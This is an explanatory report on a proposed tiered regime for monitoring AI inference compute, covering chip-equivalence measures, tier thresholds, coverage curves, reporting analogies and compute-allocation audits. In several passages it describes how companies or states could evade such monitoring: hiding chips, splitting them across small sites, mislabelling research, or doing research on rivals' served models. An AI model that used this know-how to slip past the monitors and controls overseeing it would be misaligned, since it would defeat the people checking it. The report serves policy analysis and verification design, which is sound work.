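# Tiered monitoring of AI inference providers and the capacity it leaves unmonitored

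## Why inference compute is hard to monitor and what a tiered design proposes

Tiered monitoring is a proposed way to check an international limit on AI inference, the running of trained AI models. Inference providers include a few cloud companies with enormous stocks of chips, many mid-sized hosting firms, and a large number of small operators, and no inspectorate could watch them all equally closely. Under a tiered design, inspectors account for every chip at the largest providers, take declarations from the mid-sized firms and test a random sample of them, and deliberately leave the smallest operators unchecked. Whether the limit is effective depends on how much capacity goes unmonitored and what a cheat could do with it.

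A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of data through it over weeks or months and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a customer's question, fix a bug in a program, or sort a million documents. Large training runs are rare and need big sites, but inference goes on all day, anywhere that has a copy of the weights and chips to run them on.

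Training and inference use the same AI chips, which are processors that perform many multiplications in parallel. NVIDIA sells most of them, and Google and Amazon design their own. Because chips differ in speed, total capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Use is capacity multiplied by time, so 1,000 H100-equivalents running for a day deliver 24,000 H100-equivalent hours.

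Converting other chips to H100 equivalents requires choosing which measure of performance to compare. A newer chip may do arithmetic four times as fast as an H100 but fetch data from memory only twice as fast, and inference often depends more on memory speed. A ratio that suits training can therefore misstate the capacity of a host that only serves models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development at the leading companies, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask each company to publish the ratios it uses. Parties to an international agreement would have to settle on a single table of ratios.

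### Why inference is harder to watch than training

Training is easier to monitor than inference because training runs are large and slow. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, compares the two from a cloud company's position. A company checking who rents its chips for training deals with big, identifiable clients who commit to long jobs. When the same company sells inference, it receives a great many small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Reading those requests to learn their purpose also intrudes on the people who sent them, far more than asking about one training run would.

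Some models run on hosts with no cloud company behind them. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), and engineers keep compressing capable models until they fit on consumer hardware. Ansari treats both as gaps in coverage because a regime that works only through the big providers leaves them out. The review finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis in production, but the ratings rest on documents from four vendors. "Currently deployable" means that some major provider runs the underlying technology, which is far from a working inspection system. A second rater checked seven of the twenty scores and agreed exactly on five. The evidence is about large commercial hosts and includes little on mid-sized firms and almost none on small hosts.

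Existing law offers no template for monitoring inference because its compute thresholds apply to training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations by a chip), and places extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration revoked it. The UK's emerging code, which has no statutory force, uses comparable figures. Ansari compared the three and found that inference compute triggers no duty in any of them. The EU Act does cover AI systems in use, including most of those that companies deploy internally, but nobody has worked out in detail what that means for the compute they run on.

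The gap has become more important as developers have learned to improve a model's performance by using more compute at inference. A model can sample many answers and keep the best, or reason at length before it replies. In an example from Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses repeated inference. These figures are illustrative and were not measured. If the real difference is similar, a developer could stay a hundredfold below a training threshold and make up the difference with inference, where no threshold applies.

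### What an inference limit would be for

People want to limit inference for at least three different purposes, and the same limit does not serve them all equally well.

The most ambitious aim is to cap the number of AI systems doing AI research, to prevent a feedback loop in which models help build better models, which then do the work faster. Each running copy of a model needs chips, so capping chips also caps copies. If one copy occupies eight H100-equivalents, 80,000 H100-equivalents can run 10,000 copies, and each copy can serve several agents at once. But as engineers make models need less compute to run, a fixed number of chips supports more agents every year, so a cap written in H100-equivalents would loosen unless the parties kept revising it.

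Published proposals with this aim mostly cap the compute that companies devote to AI research and development, including experiments, training and internal use of their own models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses a 10% cap as his example. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the short version of the proposal that asks for published chip ratios, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of that feedback loop, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and the delay probably insufficient. Lifland also points to a way around any such cap, which is for a company to have the research done by models that it or a rival serves to outside customers. Counting the chips in the company's research division would miss this, so inspectors would need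 to know what the inference was for.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed restricting what companies use inference for, instead of how much they run. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes his essay of 30 November, which set out principles for US federal law, and the outlet's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives the details. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve its successors. Amodei also raised the option of limiting the compute that companies may use to make models more capable, but he preferred to bar the training and deployment of models past a certain capability until adequate safeguards exist. The waiting period would be hard to check from outside because the forbidden and permitted inference run on the same machines.

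Limiting dangerous use is a different aim, and a cap on computing capacity is poorly suited to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets companies deploy powerful models widely only after tests show the risks to be manageable. Limiting capacity helps when harm grows with the number of copies running, as it might with swarms of agents probing computer networks. But someone who wants advice on making a pathogen needs only a few minutes on a few chips. Any threshold that exempts small hosts also exempts that request, so the rule has to restrict which models a host may run.

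The remaining aim is to keep developers from evading a limit on training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights based on the grades. Any meter would count these attempts as inference. A developer can also collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. If an agreement capped training but not inference, a developer could do much of the work of training while claiming to serve a model. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to record whether the output of each block of inference feeds back into training. The agreement may not need to cap inference to achieve this aim, as long as inspectors can see where the outputs go.

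### What each tier owes the inspectors

The largest providers would have to submit an inventory of their chips and where they are, and account for all their chip-hours as serving customers, internal work or idle time. Outside inspectors would check both the inventory and the declared uses, continuously or nearly so. A mid-sized host, above a capacity threshold but far smaller than the largest providers, would have to periodically file a formal declaration of what chips it has, where they are and what it does with them. It would also have to admit inspectors when selected at random. An operator below the threshold would have no such duties unless it grew past the threshold. The limit might still legally bind a small operator, but no one would inspect it for compliance.

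The regime's coverage is the capacity in the two monitored groups divided by the world total. If hosts worldwide had 10 million H100-equivalents and declared hosts above the threshold held 9.5 million of them, coverage would be 95%. More than 5% would go unmonitored, because checks would also miss chips that large hosts leave off their inventories and chip-hours lost in measurement error.

No published proposal appears to combine these tiers in a limit on inference. The design takes parts from several proposals, most of them written with training or very large projects in mind.

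Full accounting comes mainly from a working paper by Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, which had not been formally peer reviewed. They divide verification into two steps. Inspectors first confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and comply with the rules. They then rule out undeclared uses in known data centres, hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Lifland makes the same division for audits of AI companies. Baker and colleagues cover deployment as well as development, so full accounting is the part that needs the least change to apply to inference.

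The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, describes a system of verified declarations. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would verify the notice before granting access. The scheme would at first apply only to large training runs, and it needs two changes to work for inference. Hosts serve models continuously, with no start date to prompt a notice, so they would have to report on a regular schedule. A mid-sized host that owns its chips also has no compute supplier to verify its reports, so someone else would have to.

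Random inspection fills that second gap. Dean and Larsen propose random selection within each company, which would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of its projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. The tiered design selects hosts instead of projects, which is closer to how nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits. The reason for inspecting is the advisory board's view that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

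Of the parts the tiered design borrows, the exemption for small operators has the weakest support. Baker and colleagues confine their work to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so that rules can reach frontier development and mass deployment "without intruding on smaller-scale activities". The advisory board likewise wants to spare smaller entities an undue burden. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, also sets a chip threshold. The reasoning is fairly sound for training, because chips working on one large model must exchange data constantly, and spreading them over many small sites makes the work slow and awkward. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, so a hundred small hosts can each run the same model for the same client and together do nearly as much as one big host. The exemption could therefore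 weaken an inference limit much more than a training limit.

### Where international talks stand

No international agreement in force limits inference compute, and public accounts of the talks under way in late 2026 do not show that one is being negotiated.

The United States and China have made the most progress on dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks. In September they set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which use different names ("Super Intelligence Dialogue" in Washington's, "AI Dialogue" in Beijing's) but give the same purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China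 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control, and compares them instead to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of this agreement and quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain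 advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Those rules affect who can run models on whose hardware, but they are an export control that the US imposed and China opposes, and they contain no reciprocal limit.

The closest thing the UN has to a negotiation over binding limits on AI is its talks on autonomous weapons, which went badly in November. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The Geneva conference agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Under an inspection regime for data centres, those same two countries would be asked to open far more valuable sites.

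The technology for inspection is not ready either. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but they expect that operators could evade chip-based and sensor-based methods until substantial research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their results would be less certain. The UN advisory board cites experts who disagree about hardware for verifying compliance between states, with views ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

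Some analysts doubt that a limit has to wait for a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, or 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. On that estimate, the United States would lose some of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it, and Washington could regulate alone. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, expect that states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check on their rivals. Under a national rule, the tiers have to withstand companies that hide chips from their own government, but under a treaty they may have to withstand a government that helps with the hiding. Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state.

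## Where the tier boundaries are drawn

A three-tier regime needs two capacity thresholds, an upper one for full accounting and a lower one for declarations. To set each threshold, negotiators have to choose what to measure, decide whether to total it by site or by operator, and agree on a number. The most detailed published answers come from proposals to limit training, and only part of their reasoning applies to inference.

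### What a threshold can measure

The usual measure of a chip's capacity is operations per second, which depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, so a rule that didn't specify the precision could give the same chip two different capacities. US export controls avoid this with a score that multiplies speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores 15,840 either way (990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8), and a chip that scores 31,680 counts as two H100-equivalents.

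Arithmetic speed doesn't reliably predict how fast a chip can do some inference work. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A chip with half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but equally fast memory counts as half an H100-equivalent, yet it might generate text almost as fast as an H100. A host that bought only such chips could serve up to twice as many customers as you would expect from its declared capacity.

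Tier boundaries could be based on memory size. The amount of fast memory limits how large a model a host can run at full speed, because the weights have to fit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, with room left for working data. But memory size doesn't determine output, so a boundary in gigabytes would treat slow and fast machines alike. Memory speed is a better guide to how fast a model generates text, though reading a long document depends more on arithmetic speed. An inference agreement could compare each chip with a reference chip on both speeds and apply the higher ratio, so that no host gained by buying chips that are fast on only one.

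Electricity is easier to check from outside, since utilities already meter it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They still think tracking chips works better than tracking data centres. More than 80% of the power that data centres used at the time went to work other than AI, so a threshold in megawatts would also cover a lot of ordinary computing, including governments' classified networks. The work AI chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a fixed 6-megawatt threshold that corresponds to 5,000 H100-equivalents now would correspond to about 20,000 in three years.

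Revenue is a poor basis for tier boundaries, although companies already report it to tax authorities and using it would spare inspectors from counting chips. A company that runs research agents on 100,000 of its own chips earns nothing from them directly, so revenue doesn't measure the use that most worries people who want to cap AI research. It could also place a reseller that owns no chips in a high tier because of its large sales. As prices fall, a host could do more inference every year for the same income. Revenue is more useful for checking declarations, because a host that declares 400 chips and bills customers for the output of 4,000 has probably left some out.

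### The 16-chip line in the MIRI draft

The most explicit capacity threshold is in the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Companies could keep running existing models as long as the chips were kept where inspectors could monitor them.

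The rule on where chips may be located applies to every "covered chip cluster", defined as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster when they share a building, but two have exactly 16 H100s and are not covered. A single rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system is well over the limit. The bandwidth threshold is higher than internet connections outside data centres usually reach, so that people with a few chips at home don't break the rule by accident. Capacity counts only operations per second, because the drafters judge that memory matters less in training.

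The drafters give four reasons for the number 16, and the most precise one concerns time. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty would start to require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

The other reasons rest more on judgement. The drafters think that models trained on 16 chips in a realistic amount of time probably pose little risk, provided that the treaty's separate ban on some AI research holds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the threshold does not affect hobbyists and ordinary consumers. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. The drafters expect enforcement to be difficult even at 16, though they accept that the number might have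 to drop to 8.

One reader of the draft argued online that unmonitored clusters should be allowed up to 64 chips. The largest training runs at the time, which had caused no catastrophe, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the reader estimated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to do as many. If training methods improved tenfold, 16 chips would still need about 200 years, so a treaty that aimed to keep unmonitored clusters 50 years from the frontier could allow four times as many. One of the drafters replied that the disagreement was mainly about the target. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of the reader's figure, and 64 chips would reach that limit in about six months. The reader's tenfold allowance also looks small for a 50-year period. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold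 each year, or tenfold in a little over two years, although a working ban on research would presumably slow this.

The number of copies of a model that a cluster can run at once depends on its size, not on how long it has been running. If a copy occupies eight H100-equivalents, 16 chips run two copies on the first day and still run two after two years. The drafters' arithmetic for the 16-chip line assumes that a small cluster becomes dangerous only after it has run for long enough, so it gives no reason to prefer 16 over 64 or 500 when the aim is to limit inference. The points about hobbyists and hard-to-find clusters still apply, but they only show which lines would be convenient.

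Scher and colleagues needed less of an argument about inference because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their use. That judgement is now more than a year old. They also say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

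### Registering the largest clusters first

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to list every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility, and requires them to update the list at least every 90 days. An appendix sets a slower schedule, starting with the largest clusters. The table gives the deadline for each cluster size and the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10²⁴ operations.

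| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls close to when a cluster could finish a banned run started on the treaty's first day. Clusters of 10,000 or more could finish one in about a day or less, so inspectors would go to the big data centres at once to stop anyone from removing chips. Those sites could mostly keep operating where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to secure facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

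Registering the largest clusters first makes sense for an inference limit because they hold most of the capacity. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on AI supercomputers and found that the early registration deadlines cover most of the chips, while most of the clusters are small and fall under later deadlines. The tiered design in effect stops this schedule partway, so the smallest clusters are never registered.

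The drafters acknowledge that staged deadlines give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters, which have until Day 100. They accept this risk by analogy with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They also sketch a simpler timetable, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000, which would let the deadlines keep pace with the inspectors' ability to find clusters.

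### A line at thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips, more than a hundred times higher than the MIRI draft's. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

A high threshold keeps inspectors away from small users and also suits the available methods. Inspectors rely on random samples and estimates, so a small violation is hard to tell from noise. If the meters at a site with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 1%, they cannot reveal the misuse of 500 chips.

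Baker and colleagues also avoid defining the threshold by today's leading chips, since one year's industrial hardware may be a later year's consumer hardware. A threshold of "thousands of high-end chips" rises in computing power as chips improve, whereas more and more small operators would cross a fixed threshold in H100-equivalents unless the parties revised it.

Counting all the chips a single entity controls, wherever they are, suits inference better than MIRI's definition, which starts from chips that sit together or share fast connections. MIRI's approach makes sense for training, but an inference company could run 50 sites of 16 chips each with very little traffic between them. Counted by operator, that company is one host with 800 chips. Under the MIRI definition, inspectors would have to show that the sites were working together. The drawback of counting by operator is that inspectors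 need to know who really controls each site.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a buffer. Suppose an agreement aims to catch any misuse of 4,000 chips, and a company misuses 2,500 at a declared site and 1,500 at a hidden one. Inspectors who look for 4,000 at each site would miss both, but if they look for 2,000 they would catch at least one, because any split of 4,000 chips between two sites puts at least 2,000 at one of them. The same logic would lower the thresholds in a tiered regime, which would mean monitoring more hosts.

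The two proposals set such different thresholds, 16 chips and several thousand, mostly because their aims differ. The MIRI drafters want to hold AI below a fixed capability level, possibly for decades, so they have to catch training runs that were unremarkable in 2025. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely as chips and methods improve. They would monitor the newest and most capable systems so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before those systems spread.

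A cap on the number of AI systems doing research doesn't exactly fit either aim, because it depends on total capacity, and many small hosts can together supply a lot of it. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. They think only two of their six approaches to verification might work on small deployments: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Whistleblowers and interviews would be less reliable because a small deployment involves few people.

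### The coverage curve

Where to draw a tier boundary depends partly on how much capacity each extra host brings under monitoring. An analyst can show this with a coverage curve, which plots the cumulative share of the world's capacity as hosts are added from largest to smallest. The curve climbs steeply through the largest providers and then flattens.

Consider a hypothetical world with 10 million H100-equivalents. Twenty providers, each with more than 50,000, hold 8 million in total. Another 400 hosts, each with between 500 and 50,000, hold 1.5 million, and smaller operators hold the remaining 0.5 million. A monitoring threshold of 50,000 covers 80% of capacity with 20 providers, an average of 4 percentage points each. Lowering the threshold to 500 raises coverage to 95%, but the 400 added hosts average only 3,750 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.04 points each, so it takes 107 of them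 to match one average large provider.

Those 400 hosts would differ a great deal in size. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold cut in the line multiplies the number of clusters above it by a constant factor. In the invented fleet, cutting the line from 50,000 to 500 raises the number of hosts above it from 20 to 420, a factor of 21. That is two tenfold cuts, so each multiplies the number by the square root of 21, about 4.6, and a line at 5,000 would have about 92 hosts above it.

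Under the same assumption, each band of sizes has 4.6 times as many hosts as the band above it, but they are a tenth the size on average, so the band holds about 46% as much capacity. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the middle tier therefore divide into roughly 1 million in hosts above 5,000 and 0.5 million in hosts below that size. Extending the tier down to 50 would add about 0.2 million.

| Line (H100-equivalents) | Hosts above it | Coverage | Coverage that each added host buys |
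|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 points |
| 5,000 | about 90 | about 90% | about 0.14 points |
| 500 | 420 | 95% | about 0.014 points |
| 50 | about 1,900 | about 97% | about 0.0014 points |

Lowering the line from 500 to 50 would more than quadruple the number of hosts above it but add only about two points of coverage, so a line somewhere in the hundreds looks attractive. But the 5% of capacity below a line at 500 comes to 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 62,500 copies of a model that needs eight each. Whether an agreement can tolerate that depends on how much of this capacity one actor could gather, which the curve doesn't show.

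The curve also needs a figure for the capacity of hosts below the line, which are the ones that file nothing.

### Two reporting thresholds in practice

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program drew a similar line, requiring a facility to report each year if it emitted more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit used to add different gases together much as the H100-equivalent is used to add different chips. When designing the rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered basing the threshold on actual emissions or on capacity, and applying it to whole facilities or to single units. It estimated that a 25,000-tonne threshold would cover about 10,000 facilities and 85% of national emissions. A 10,000-tonne threshold would have cost small businesses more, including small factories and commercial buildings.

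The coverage estimate held up. According to EPA, just over 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported for 2023, and their data covered about 85–90% of US emissions. EPA (2023) notes in a fact sheet that most small businesses fell below the reporting threshold. Emissions were also concentrated among the facilities that did report. By EPA's count, 79% of them emitted less than 250,000 tonnes each in 2022, while the 631 largest emitted 1.81 billion tonnes in total.

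Much of the coverage came from companies that sell fuel. In slightly older EPA figures, about 7,600 facilities reported their own emissions, which made up about half the national total. Roughly 1,000 suppliers of products such as fuels raised coverage to 85–90% by reporting the emissions their products would cause when customers burned them. On average, each supplier added five or six times as much coverage as each facility. The counterparts in an AI agreement would be the companies that make and sell chips, whose records would include buyers too small to file declarations. Chip sales would reveal less than fuel sales, however, because burning a tonne of fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, whereas a chip sale shows who has the capacity but not what they use it for.

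Power plants, refineries and several other kinds of facility had to report whatever their emissions, according to EPA's *Why did some facilities that have emissions below 25,000 metric tons CO2e*. An inference agreement could similarly require any host that runs a dangerous model to file a declaration, however few chips it has. Agriculture and land use did not have to report at all, so some of the missing 10–15% was due to the exemption of whole sectors rather than the size of the emitter. Governments might ask for a similar exemption for military data centres, and lowering the capacity threshold would not bring exempt centres back in.

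Facilities also determined for themselves whether they had to report, using EPA's methods for calculating emissions. A similar regime for inference would need to check some of the hosts that claim to be just below the reporting threshold, as well as those that report being above it.

The EU's 2023 energy-efficiency law is closer to the subject. It requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to publish data on their energy use, and the European Commission says the purpose is to build an evidence base for the whole sector. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, 500 kilowatts would power about 400. That is close to the invented fleet's lower tier boundary, but a site above the EU's threshold may have no AI chips.

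The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association, told operators that the reporting duty applied whether or not their country had written the directive into national law, but that national rules could vary. An international agreement on inference would also face differing national rules, with more countries involved and weaker courts to enforce it.

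Consultants checked compliance in a separate study, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), by comparing the number of data centres that reported in each member state with an estimate of how many existed. They also calculated what share of the reporting sites exceeded 500 kilowatts, because the count would include any sites that reported voluntarily. One of their energy-efficiency comparisons covers only countries with ten or more reporting sites, which suggests that some countries had fewer.

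The consultants took their baseline figures from trade publications and commercial directories, including Data Center Map. Operators submit and maintain most of that directory's listings themselves, so a company that preferred not to report could also be missing from the list used to identify companies that hadn't reported. AI chips are a better starting point for a baseline count because, by Scher and Thiergart's figures, fewer than 20 fabrication plants make them.

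## Full accounting at the largest providers

Full accounting works like bookkeeping, with chip-hours in place of money. A provider with 100,000 H100-equivalents must account for 33.6 million H100-equivalent hours every two weeks, and outside auditors check whether its account is true.

Lifland calls full accounting by an AI company "verified compute allocation disclosures". The company regularly reports how much of its compute went to AI research, safety research and customers, and third-party auditors check the report, ideally with government support. He thinks publishing the results helps but matters less than checking them. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs such accounts, even if the plan never mentions compute. Amodei's waiting period, for example, delays a company's internal use of a new model. To confirm that nobody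 inside the company is using the model, auditors have to know what all its internal chips are running and that it has no others. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

In Dean and Larsen's detailed procedure, a company logs its work, sorts the hours into categories, publishes the totals and submits to an audit. They wrote it for companies that develop frontier models, but the largest inference providers also include cloud companies that rent out chips. A cloud company can count the chip-hours each customer used without knowing what the customer ran. Accounting for its whole fleet would require both its own rental figures and its largest customers' logs, and auditors would have to check that the two agree.

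### The inventory and the workload log

Providers already keep most of the information the inventory needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper on chip-based controls, they track their hardware, chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. Auditors still need evidence from outside the company, such as chip makers' sales records or a physical count, because a provider could account perfectly for 100,000 chips and leave out another 20,000.

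For each block of work, the log records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the kind of work. A research job needs its code and datasets. Customer inference needs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. Internal inference, such as that used by a company's own coding agents, needs a link to any AI research jobs it launched, and the entries for those jobs need a link back to the agent that started them. In Dean and Larsen's invented sample log, one entry is for a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours and another covers 52,000 tokens for a single customer.

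If the aim is to limit how many AI systems do AI research, the pointers may be the most valuable fields. When an agent launches an experiment that launches more agents, an auditor can follow the pointers back to whoever started the chain.

The log also includes transcripts of each customer's exchanges with the model, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention contract, in which the provider promises not to store the text. For those customers, auditors would have only token counts and account names. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days, so an annual audit would come too late to read most of the other customers' transcripts.

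### Sorting the chip-hours

The company converts all the hours to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers sort them by purpose. Dean and Larsen divide the work mainly by whether it makes AI more capable. Work that does counts as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports either.

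The table applies the percentages from Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down to a provider with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Use | Share | H100-equivalent hours per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 21.5 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 million |
| Serving customers, with outputs that feed back into training | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million |
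| Other research | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

Dean and Larsen add the third row's 2% to the capabilities total, bringing it to 66%, because the outputs in that row help to train new models. In their matching example of a company that is slowing down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

An inference limit would need a different breakdown, because the example has no line for internal inference. The company has already divided it between the two research categories, so a reader can't tell how much of the 64% was training and how much was agents writing code. The log records internal inference separately, so the company could publish the figure, but an agreement would have to require it.

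Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities work crisply and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with work that falls outside the definition. Policymakers have run into similar trouble with existing laws. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for better standards. One of their aims is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks responsibly. An inference cap that counted safeguard classifiers would discourage them, because a company could free up 4% of its chips by checking for less misuse.

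Auditors can examine some entries more closely than others. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. That suits training and big experiments, but inference comes in millions of small requests, so auditors would do better to rank accounts by total use over the fortnight.

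Idle time includes backup machines, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. In the example it is 7% of all hours, more than the company uses for safeguard classifiers. If a company calculated idle time by subtracting the logged hours from the total, the hours would add up even if some work were missing from the log. Auditors therefore need to measure idle time separately.

### Disclosure and audit

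Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the allocation, describe the method, list the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also include about 30 projects chosen at random from the work that the company had classed as non-capabilities.

The sample can be small because companies would draw it so often. If 5% of the compute in that category belonged on the capabilities side, 30 draws weighted by compute would include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time. Over two reports, the chance would be about 95%. If only 1% were mislabelled, a single report would include such a project about a quarter of the time. Detecting the mislabelling would still depend on a reader recognising the project from its description, which the company writes.

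The penalty for a false report depends on where the company publishes it. Dean and Larsen would have companies report first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law, where misreporting carries real liability. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully. They still see a risk that executives will lie, staff will conspire without the leadership's knowledge, or a company will game the categories without explicitly lying. To discourage gaming, they want companies to state outright that they are not misclassifying research or doing it on other companies' chips.

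Even so, they judge that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. An audit that relies on the company's own logs can find inconsistencies but not a false account that is consistent, so the auditors need evidence that the company doesn't control.

### Recording the traffic

A visit to the data centre provides little evidence by itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

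*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one such tool. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of the data passing through, a short string that changes if the data change at all but doesn't reveal their contents. The auditor would keep the hashes and the provider would keep the data. Later the auditor would choose some hashes at random, and the provider would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. The provider couldn't rewrite its records undetected, because the new version wouldn't match the hash.

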